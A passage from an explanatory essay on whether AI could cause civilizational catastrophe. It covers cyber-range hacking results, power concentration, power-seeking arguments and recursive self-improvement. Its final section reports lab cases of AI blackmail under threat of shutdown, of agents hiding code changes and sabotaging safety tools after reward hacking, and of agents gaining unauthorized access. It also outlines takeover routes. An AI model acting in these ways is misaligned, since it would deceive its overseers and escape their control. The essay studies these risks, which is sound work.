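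The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges and lets AI models attack them. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network. A full break-in takes 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The AI Security Institute reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the model also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system.

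In December, AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a harder range, a company network with stronger security that the institute built in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber agency. Unlike The Last Ones, whose designers had planted a sequence of weaknesses for an attacker to find, Zero Energy had no planted way in, so a model had to discover one.

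| Range | What it simulates | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | same | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | company network with stronger security | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
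| Zero Energy | same | GPT-6 Astra | every completed run |
| Zero Energy | same | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The median cost was $168. Nobody helped the model during the attack, but three conditions made it easier: the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model more initial access than the designers intended. The institute cautions that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use, where their safeguards are on.

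Still, the test shows a large advance, because GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt on the same range. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 39% on hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, which Irregular calls Elite.

OpenAI calls its threshold for this kind of ability "Critical". A model can reach it with either of two abilities. The first is finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI said before releasing Astra that it could not rule out this level, and the AI Security Institute says its result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for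 both models. Zero Energy looks more like the second ability, and Irregular's Elite results are a reason to doubt that GPT-6 Astra has the first.

#### From one network to a whole society

If the Zero Energy result carried over to real companies, attacking a thousand networks at $168 each would cost $168,000, which many criminal groups could afford. The difficulty would be in using those break-ins to cause harm on a civilizational scale.

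Real organizations may have people watching for intruders, who can disconnect machines and lock the attacker out. Taking over a company's office computers doesn't give an attacker control of its turbines or pumps. The Cooling Tower result shows that a model can sometimes attack industrial equipment too, at least in a simulation, but operators can often run equipment by hand. If an attack only switches off the power, engineers can switch it back on. To disable a society for months, an attacker would have to destroy equipment that is slow to replace, or keep breaking in faster than people could recover.

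The attacks would also have to succeed in many places at about the same time. Suppose a country's electricity came from 20 separate operators, and an attacker had a 90% chance of disabling each one. If the attempts were independent, the chance of disabling all 20 would be

0.9^20 ≈ 12%

Real systems are not independent, though. If all 20 operators used the same software, a single unknown flaw could expose them all, and the chance of breaching all 20 could be close to 90%. Shared software is therefore one of the main concerns in a society-wide attack. It also helps defenders, because one repair can protect everyone who installs it. In November 2026 the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, said the developers of Linux, which runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns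 cyber chief*.

It is unclear whether AI will help cyber attackers or defenders more. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks it currently favors attackers, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). He argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. For example, a defender's AI could wrongly shut down a hospital's computers, causing the same harm as an attack, while an attacker whose AI makes a mistake can usually try again. Safeguards at the leading companies may not delay attackers for long. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trailed the best models in hacking skill by less than in 2025, when the gap was 6 to 10 months. That comparison covers progress only up to February 2026, before the most recent jumps.

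Attacks outside the laboratory have been much more ordinary. In September 2026, cyberattacks had still not risen to match the record number of flaws that software makers were fixing. By late November, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but none exploited a new kind of weakness. In the headline of *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC warns of AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years.

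Attackers' motives also limit the danger. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change their goals. Criminals want ransoms, which they couldn't spend if the economy collapsed, and most governments want an advantage over a rival they expect to coexist with. These reasons for restraint might not apply to a state at war or an AI system with its own aims.

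There is good evidence that AI can break into computer networks, but only weak evidence that it could bring down a society by doing so. It is more plausible that a cyberattack would worsen a larger disaster, for instance by crippling hospitals during an epidemic.

### Seizing power with AI

Dictators have always depended on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall and workers can strike, and some coups have failed because enough people refused to go along. AI could remove much of that protection. A person or group that controlled the most capable systems could use them to watch opponents, run ministries and eventually direct armed machines, and if the developers had trained those systems to obey, nobody in the chain of command would be left to refuse.

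A regime of this kind might kill relatively few people and keep society running, but it would be an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever overthrow it.

The hardest part of using AI to seize power is probably getting control of physical force. A company with highly capable software but no army could still be stopped by a state that has one. The people best placed to seize power may therefore be those who already hold some, such as a president who wants to stay in office after losing an election. They would also need to keep their advantage in AI until opponents at home and abroad could no longer stop them.

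Measures introduced for protection could also concentrate power. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes a government that introduces surveillance to stop rogue actors from using dangerous AI, which may be necessary, and then gradually extends it to other purposes. A policy that reduces the risk of an engineered epidemic could therefore increase the risk of a permanent dictatorship.

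The evidence for this threat comes from history and expert opinion. Past coups and police states show that people will seize power when they can and will use new technology to keep it. No government has yet replaced its soldiers and officials with AI, which is the step that would make this threat new.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to estimate the danger from 24 AI risks over the next five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Over three rounds, the experts could revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasoning. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from extreme centralization of power at more than 10%, even if governments and companies took practical steps to prevent it.

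That 10% is the experts' estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome, which the survey defined as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale harm to something like democracy. An event can meet that definition without threatening civilization, as Hurricane Katrina did by costing more than $100 billion. The 10% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of permanent dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues describe the estimates as summaries of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies.

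### War between states

AI could help start a war that nobody wanted. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes three ways this might happen. A race to develop AI could convince governments that whoever wins will dominate the future, which would raise the stakes of any dispute. AI could help invent weapons more destructive than nuclear ones. And automated military systems could miscalculate, or weaken nuclear deterrence.

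Nuclear deterrence works because each side believes the other could strike back even after a surprise attack. Suppose one country developed an AI that could track all of its rival's missile submarines. The rival would then have reason to fear losing its ability to retaliate, and in a crisis it might fire first. This could happen even if the AI worked as intended, or if it didn't work but the rival believed it did.

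False information is another danger. RAND researchers considered an AI that persuades leaders that an enemy is about to attack, and one that feeds them manipulated technical signals. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The incident shows that automated warnings can fail badly and that human judgment can catch the failure. A government might lose that safeguard if it let a machine decide, or left people too little time to question a warning.

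A crisis becomes a catastrophe only if leaders decide to use nuclear weapons, or delegate that decision, and the fighting keeps escalating. Nuclear states have been through many crises since 1945 without using them. That record is encouraging, but people made the decisions and usually had time to talk, so it can't show what will happen if AI shortens that time.

This route requires less of AI than the others because the weapons already exist, and the system doesn't have to want to harm people or be smarter than they are. But evidence is lacking on how much AI adds to a danger that has existed for decades. No war has provided evidence of AI pushing nuclear states toward a strike, and the argument relies on theories of deterrence and on past accidents.

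### Losing influence without an attack

People might also lose control of their future without being attacked. In this scenario, called gradual disempowerment, AI takes over economic and political roles one at a time, usually because it does the work better or more cheaply, until human choices have little effect on what happens. Musk's prediction that humans probably won't be in control in ten years is compatible with both gradual disempowerment and a sudden takeover.

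Ordinary people have influence partly because governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers. If AI did nearly all of this work, a government could raise its money from a few AI companies and ignore everyone else with few consequences. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Many political scientists think the governments of these countries answer less to citizens because they depend less on citizens' taxes. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, shows that this outcome isn't inevitable.

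Competition could push organizations to keep handing authority to AI even if most people disliked it. A company that had a person review every decision would be slower than a rival that let AI decide, and a military that did the same might lose a battle. Each organization could have a good reason to hand over a little more authority, although the combined result would be one that none of them had chosen.

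Skeptics can reply that people would still own the companies and elect the governments. Voters could tax the profits of AI and share them out, or keep certain jobs for humans by law, as they already do with juries. Machines have replaced human work for more than two centuries, while people in industrial countries have mostly become richer and gained political rights. The dispute is whether this history still applies. Earlier machines needed people to design, run and repair them, which gave workers a source of bargaining power that they would lose if AI could do those jobs too.

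Skeptics have most reason to doubt the last step, in which the loss becomes permanent. A society that relies heavily on AI can still reverse course if its people keep the legal power to do so, the knowledge to run things themselves and the ability to enforce their decisions. Dependence would become an existential catastrophe only if all of that faded before people acted.

The evidence for this route is the least direct. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, but wide use doesn't show that people are unable to overrule these systems. No experiment can reproduce decades of social change, and an early stage of disempowerment would look much like ordinary automation. Researchers could still watch for warning signs, such as a steady fall in wages' share of national income, or officials who almost never reject an AI's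 recommendation. They could also test whether a hospital or a tax office can still function for a week with its AI systems switched off.

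## Why would an AI system turn against people, and does the argument hold?

RAND's researchers asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, and left open why it would try. The usual answer doesn't require the system to hate people, or to be conscious. It would harm them because they stood in the way of something else it was trying to do. Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. People will build AI agents that plan ahead and outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, hacking and persuasion.
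2. Some of these agents will have aims their developers did not intend.
3. Having resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any aim, so agents with unintended aims will tend to seek power over people.
4. Some of them will get it, despite people's efforts to stop them.
5. The result will be extinction or a permanent loss of control over humanity's future.

A model can develop unintended aims because developers don't write its aims in directly. They reward good behaviour during training, and the model may learn to pursue something other than what they meant to reward. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that this happens, although he rejects the argument as a whole. In one of his examples, a system was rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.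 Another system, trained to open chests with keys, learned to pursue the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

The third premise relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates this with Stuart Russell's line "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee still has a reason to stop people from switching it off. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith lists other such subgoals, including acquiring resources, becoming more capable and preventing changes to one's own aims. He also gives a small-scale example from an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and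 ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, but they learned to take the ramps and lock them away before the seekers could use them.

An AI system with an unintended aim won't necessarily seek power. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its aims, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. That could do serious harm, but the system isn't hacking into more computers or resisting repair. He worries about systems that would do such things because, unlike a nuclear leak, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the effort, they would work against anyone trying to fix the problem.

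### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. He divides the argument into six steps and estimates the probability that each will come true by 2070 if all the earlier ones do.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable agents that plan and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
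| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Agents that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some agents in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

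His reasons for hope mostly concern the middle rows of the table. He expects smaller accidents to give people some warning and companies to have strong incentives to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. He also thinks damage on that scale, equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the disempowerment of everyone. But he thinks a world that had already let that much damage happen would be in a dire position to prevent disempowerment.

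Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for all the steps, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note raising that estimate to more than 10%, but gave no new figures for the six steps.

Changing one or two inputs can move the total considerably. Someone impressed by the AI agents of 2026 might raise the first step to 95%, which gives 7.5%. Doubling the third step alone, on the difficulty of building safe agents, from 40% to 80% gives 10.3%, which matches Carlsmith's revision. Doubling the fifth step as well gives 20.6%. A reader who thinks safe agents will be fairly easy to build might put the third step at 10%, which gives 1.3%. The highest and lowest of these totals differ by a factor of 16, even though they use the same estimates for the other steps.

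### Does splitting the claim into steps lower the answer?

Yudkowsky has criticized this kind of calculation as the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to call any single step 99% likely, so a longer list tends to produce a lower total. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to about 35%, while ten at 99% multiply to about 90%. People may also estimate a later step without fully imagining that the earlier ones have happened. If AI agents had already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, many safeguards would have failed, and the next step should look more likely than it does today. Disaster could also happen without one of the steps, for instance if someone built a dangerous agent out of curiosity.

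Carlsmith raises these problems himself. He replies that shortening an argument can hide steps without removing them, and that some outcomes do require many things to happen. He would add a percentage point or two for routes that don't fit his premises. As a check, he condensed the six steps into three and got 65% × 35% × 20% = 4.6%. This check is only weak reassurance because he was already used to thinking in terms of his original answer.

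The bias can also work in the other direction. If someone lists five things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and gives each a 90% chance, multiplying those chances gives only a 59% chance of survival.

In his 2021 review, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares used the report's three steps and reached 77%, which suggests that splitting the argument into steps matters less than the probabilities assigned to them.

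| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable planning agents become feasible | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| The dangerous ones disempower humanity, and this is an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| All three | 5% | 77% |

Soares and Carlsmith disagree most about the last step, whether people could still contain dangerous agents already in use. Soares's figure for it is almost five times Carlsmith's.

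### The case for near-certain disaster

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding. They begin by claiming that companies grow AI models rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's behaviour scores well. Nobody, including the developers, can look at those numbers and tell what goals the model will have once it is much more capable.

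They expect a superintelligence to have strange goals that would be hard to predict from its training. Natural selection favoured only ancestors who passed on their genes, yet it produced people who use contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. Someone who knew only what natural selection favoured could not have predicted either. Similarly, training an AI to be helpful might give it a mix of goals that led to helpful behaviour in training but to something else once it had more options. They think very few of the goals a superintelligence might have would be best served by keeping humans alive and free. They expect it to use the planet's energy and matter for its own purposes, and people to die as a result.

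They also think humanity would lose the conflict. They compare it to chess, where someone playing the best program can predict that the program will win without being able to predict its moves. They add that engineers usually make technology safe by learning from failures, but methods tested on weaker AI systems would have to work the first time on one strong enough to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to fix a mistake.

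In his comments on Carlsmith, Soares says he thinks the main obstacle to an AI gaining overwhelming power is high-quality thinking, not factories or armies. He says an AI with an internet connection could earn money anonymously and pay people to do laboratory work, and might design microscopic machines that spread into everyone's blood and then kill everyone at once. He expects such abilities to appear suddenly, because an AI that understands 90% of how to build such a machine does not get 90% of its effect.

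Carlsmith answered that technologies usually improve gradually. The first powered aircraft flew only hundreds of feet in 1903, and it was many years before one crossed the Atlantic. He also found it harder to describe how an AI could take over without microscopic machines, engineered disease or almost unlimited hacking ability. Soares thought a sufficiently capable system would clearly have such means. The cyberattack tests of 2026 make the assumption about hacking more plausible than it was in 2021, but microscopic machines in the blood are still hypothetical.

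The comparison with natural selection has a weakness too. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people can control much of the process that creates AI. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that people can control the process without controlling the result, and the tomato and key examples support this. But for their thesis to hold, nearly every superintelligence that anyone could build with present methods must have aims that are fatal to humanity, and examples of odd aims can't establish that.

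### Would an unintended aim lead to a takeover?

Thorstad's main objection is that although power would help with most goals, it doesn't follow that most agents will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him reach many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe on these grounds has to show that AI agents will lack such restraints.

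Carlsmith had discussed a similar objection. He says most people don't devote their lives to getting rich because it takes great effort and is unlikely to succeed, but most would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar check. Laws, their own ethics, and other people of similar ability also restrain them. Rivals and courts would have less power to restrain an AI far more capable than anyone around it, so its restraint would depend mainly on its values. Carlsmith admits that instrumental convergence is one of the topics on which his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

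The dispute is therefore about how badly an AI's values could go wrong. Thorstad notes that a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. A takeover requires a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or so much weight to another goal that it outweighs everything else. He thinks modern language models make such extreme errors less likely because they understand instructions in context. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and explained why that would be wrong.

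The test shows that the model can recognize a monstrous plan, which the key-collecting system could not have done. But a good answer to a moral question doesn't show what a model would do with real power, and Thorstad himself says that a system aiming to disempower people would have reason to hide it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that developers who penalize every grab for power they notice may end up rewarding systems for seeking power discreetly.

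Simon Goldstein has written on both sides of this question. Thorstad relies partly on a 2023 paper in which Goldstein and a co-author argued that agents built on language models reduce the risk of catastrophe. But Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in a later reply to critics, defend the concern that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones, and call the track record of alignment techniques uninspiring.

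#### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents will tend to seek power. The best-known result, published by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, is about an agent that moves between a limited number of states, each with a reward. In a simple example, the agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two spots and stay in whichever it prefers. Shutdown and the two spots are randomly assigned different rewards. The highest reward is in the room two times out of three, so an agent that cares about the long run usually does better by avoiding shutdown. With 99 spots, avoiding shutdown would be better 99 times out of 100.

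Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as the value an agent could expect to obtain from there, averaged over the rewards it might have:

power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [best achievable value from *s* − reward at *s*]

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about the future. Subtracting the reward at *s* leaves only what the agent can still achieve, and the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. They prove that states with more options have at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards, and that moving toward those states tends to be optimal.

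Thorstad accepts the proofs but doesn't think they support a takeover. An agent with power in this sense is well placed to reach its goals, whatever they are, and those could be harmless, such as saving the whales. He also shows that the method proves too much by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will go there and stay. Either developers could make AI safe by offering it Dreamland, or a clever agent would see that counting many kinds of sheep is no better than counting one, in which case the number of options is not a good guide to behaviour.

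Thorstad's third objection is the strongest. We learn little about the rewards an agent will actually have by shuffling rewards at random. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more criminal versions of him. But none of this makes him likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing shaped his values, just as training shapes an AI's.

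Even within the mathematics, an action that leads to more power isn't always the better choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small environment in which one action leads to more power than another (¾ compared with ⅔ on the measure above) but is the best choice only a third of the time. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that a narrower version of instrumental convergence is true and important, but concedes that it often doesn't predict what an agent will do, because no useful definition of power ranks all the agent's options.

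The theorems therefore add little to the case for a takeover. They explain why an agent with randomly chosen aims would avoid shutdown, but nobody chooses an AI's aims at random. The case depends on which aims training produces, and researchers can investigate that only by testing real systems.

### Could people step in?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticize a different part of the argument by distinguishing what an AI system can do from the power it has. However intelligent a system is, it can't move money or run a power station unless someone gives it access. They expect most harm to arise when organizations put AI to use, which usually happens slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, safety doesn't depend on giving a model perfect values, just as a bank's security doesn't depend on every employee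 being honest. People can test a system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones, limit its permissions, monitor it and shut it off.

Self-driving car companies, for example, had to earn access to the roads, and a regulator could take it away. Cruise lost its permit to run driverless cars in California after an accident in 2023, while its rival Waymo expanded.

People who believe in the risk have two good replies. First, Carlsmith argues that a system with long-term aims might behave well through every test and years of use, until it had enough influence to stop cooperating. Its good behaviour on small tasks would then be weak evidence of how it would behave on large ones. Second, a company can use a powerful model internally before anyone outside sees it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which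 OpenAI's agents, while still being tested, gained unauthorized internet access and broke into another company's systems. Waiting to act until the product reached customers would have been too late to prevent this.

Better isolation might have stopped the agents, and isolation is the kind of control Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, so the incident doesn't refute their argument. It does show that AI companies have to apply such controls internally too, and that an agent may obtain access nobody gave it.

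#### Three popular objections

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstructed three objections that critics often make in the media and found all three inadequate. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 call for a pause in AI development.

The objection closest to Narayanan and Kapoor's view is that humanity would pass several checkpoints before disaster and could stop at any of them. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, unstoppable computer is "don't build one". Others add that an AI would depend on people for electricity and chips, and that people could switch it off or refuse to give it weapons. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could acquire money, hack into the systems it needed and copy itself to many places. They see more promise in stopping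 before anyone builds one, but doubt that people would recognize when to stop or agree to do so. No leading AI company joined the pause the institute called for.

The first half of that reply relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that such a system would get around each obstacle because it would, by definition, plan and persuade far better than people. But some obstacles are physical. RAND's researchers thought an AI would have to keep itself running without human maintenance to finish off humanity, and even a very skilled planner would need time to build a power station. Swoboda and colleagues' doubts about stopping in advance are stronger, because competition gives each company a reason to continue even if all would prefer to stop.

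Another objection is that AI is dangerous only because of human failings such as greed and carelessness, so society should work on those and needn't study takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues answer that harm might come from several research groups that each act sensibly but whose results combine badly. A critic could call that carelessness too, but then every technological disaster would count as a result of human failings, and the objection would no longer give any guidance. Someone would still have to study the scenarios to learn which failings matter most.

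The third objection is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues grant that there may be some trade-offs, but they found little evidence of such distraction. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. The objection is also about where people should focus their attention, so even if it were right, it would leave open whether AI could destroy civilization.

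### Would AI speed up its own development?

Recursive self-improvement would make the first and fourth premises more plausible, because very capable agents could arrive sooner than expected and people would have less time to notice and respond to problems. The argument doesn't strictly depend on it, though. Carlsmith emphasizes it less than many earlier writers did, and in his 2021 comments Soares did not rely heavily on AI speeding up research before it became dangerous.

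The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Thorstad objects in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) that it wouldn't follow if each improvement were much harder to find than the last. He also argues that one slow part of the process can hold up the rest. The AI researcher François Chollet also criticizes the idea, citing diminishing returns, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

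#### What AI already does in AI research

AI now does a large part of the work inside the companies that develop it. Chan and colleagues, who include Hinton, Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, collect the companies' figures. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. AI did 1% of the company's research and development work on its own, with people giving only broad oversight, in March 2026 and 26% by August. The best systems finish AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, although GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

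Research involves choosing what to try as well as writing code. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic compared research decisions made by its staff with those made by its models. Claude Mythos Preview's choices were better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

Forecasts for the next few years vary even within one company. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Anthropic has described three possible futures. In the one it judged most likely, AI keeps speeding up software engineering while humans keep control of model research.

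#### How strong the feedback has to be

AI can contribute a lot to research without making progress accelerate indefinitely. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or computing power. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. By their estimate, gaining a point requires algorithms roughly 15% more efficient, and 1% more research effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. For progress to keep accelerating, each extra point would therefore have to make research at least 15% more productive.

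For the actual figure, they took a fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's engineers reported, and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8:

needed: 1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 15% per point

reported: 4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9% per point

The 6.5 is their estimate of how strongly the index responds to more efficient algorithms. On these numbers, the feedback exists but is too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself. The 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the engineers' fourfold gain an overestimate. A separate survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would give only about 4% per point.

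But the 9% is also an average, and recent models seem to help more than earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of those 16 points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out reaching the threshold soon.

Chan and colleagues consider a later stage, in which AI does all the research. They use a number, r, to represent the balance between a growing AI workforce and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. The estimates come from limited data and simplified models. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that gains over a few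 generations of AI don't show that the acceleration would last.

#### What could slow it down

A shortage of computing power is one of the most serious obstacles. Researchers have to test their ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. A million AI researchers would be of limited use if they had to wait for the same chips. They might not have to if small experiments reliably predict what works in large models, but Chan and colleagues consider the evidence for that mixed.

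Training data could also run short, particularly outside fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer at once. Developers can train a model to write faster code through millions of simulated attempts, but they can't use that method to teach it how a new drug affects patients. AI might therefore become superhuman at AI research and hacking well before it could run a factory or a military campaign. That would give people more time to prepare for some dangers, though perhaps not for cyberattacks.

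Politics could also slow AI development. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Training time limits how quickly AI systems could build better successors. Training a leading model can take three months or more, which allows about four generations a year, however capable the AI systems doing the research are. Developers could get around this by improving a model after its main training or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how far those methods can go. Saving time would also leave people less time to check each new model before it started work on the next one. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could use that work to pass its aims on to its successors.

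## Have AI systems acted against their developers' wishes?

By 2023, AI systems had acted against their developers' wishes, mostly in small ways. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) examined two premises of the argument for an AI takeover, unintended aims and power-seeking, and found strong evidence that systems exploit badly specified goals. In a boat-racing game, OpenAI rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course. The agent drove in a circle, crashing and catching fire, instead of racing to the finish, because that earned the most points. Outside games, healthcare software introduced in 2019 judged how sick patients were by predicting what their care would cost. Because the health system spent less on Black patients, the software rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses.

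Hadshar found no public example of an AI system seeking power. She concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that the danger was large or that there was none. Researchers she interviewed suggested that the AI systems of the time weren't capable or goal-directed enough to seek power. If so, the lack of examples didn't count against the theory. The theory is easier to test now that agents can pursue a goal for days.

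Three questions help compare newer findings with Hadshar's: whether the system acted outside its instructions, whether it sought power for its own ends, and whether people lost the ability to stop it. For the boat, the answer to all three is no, because it did exactly what its reward encouraged.

### Blackmail and sabotage in the laboratory

In 2025 Anthropic put AI models in charge of email at a fictional company. Each model could read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of tests, according to The Jerusalem Post, and in one run it threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies, running the scenario 100 times on each, and found similar behaviour in many of them. The models were most likely to misbehave when they faced replacement or when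 their assigned goals conflicted. Telling them not to harm people or exploit private information made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it.

Anthropic later attributed the blackmail to training data, specifically internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and said it had removed the behaviour from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. That is encouraging, but a company can train a model to behave well in a well-known scenario without fixing the underlying tendency. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic described agents that altered records, hid a change to code, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human who was acting on their behalf.

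A second experiment, published by Anthropic in November 2025, looked at where such behaviour might come from. Anthropic trained a model on real programming tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. Once the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that it cooperated with malicious actors, sabotaged safety tools and hid its intentions 70% of the time. When researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken the tool in 12% of runs. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting greatly reduced the other misbehaviour, though it went on cheating. One explanation is that the model no longer learned to associate cheating with being a system that breaks rules.

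#### Why laboratory rates don't carry over

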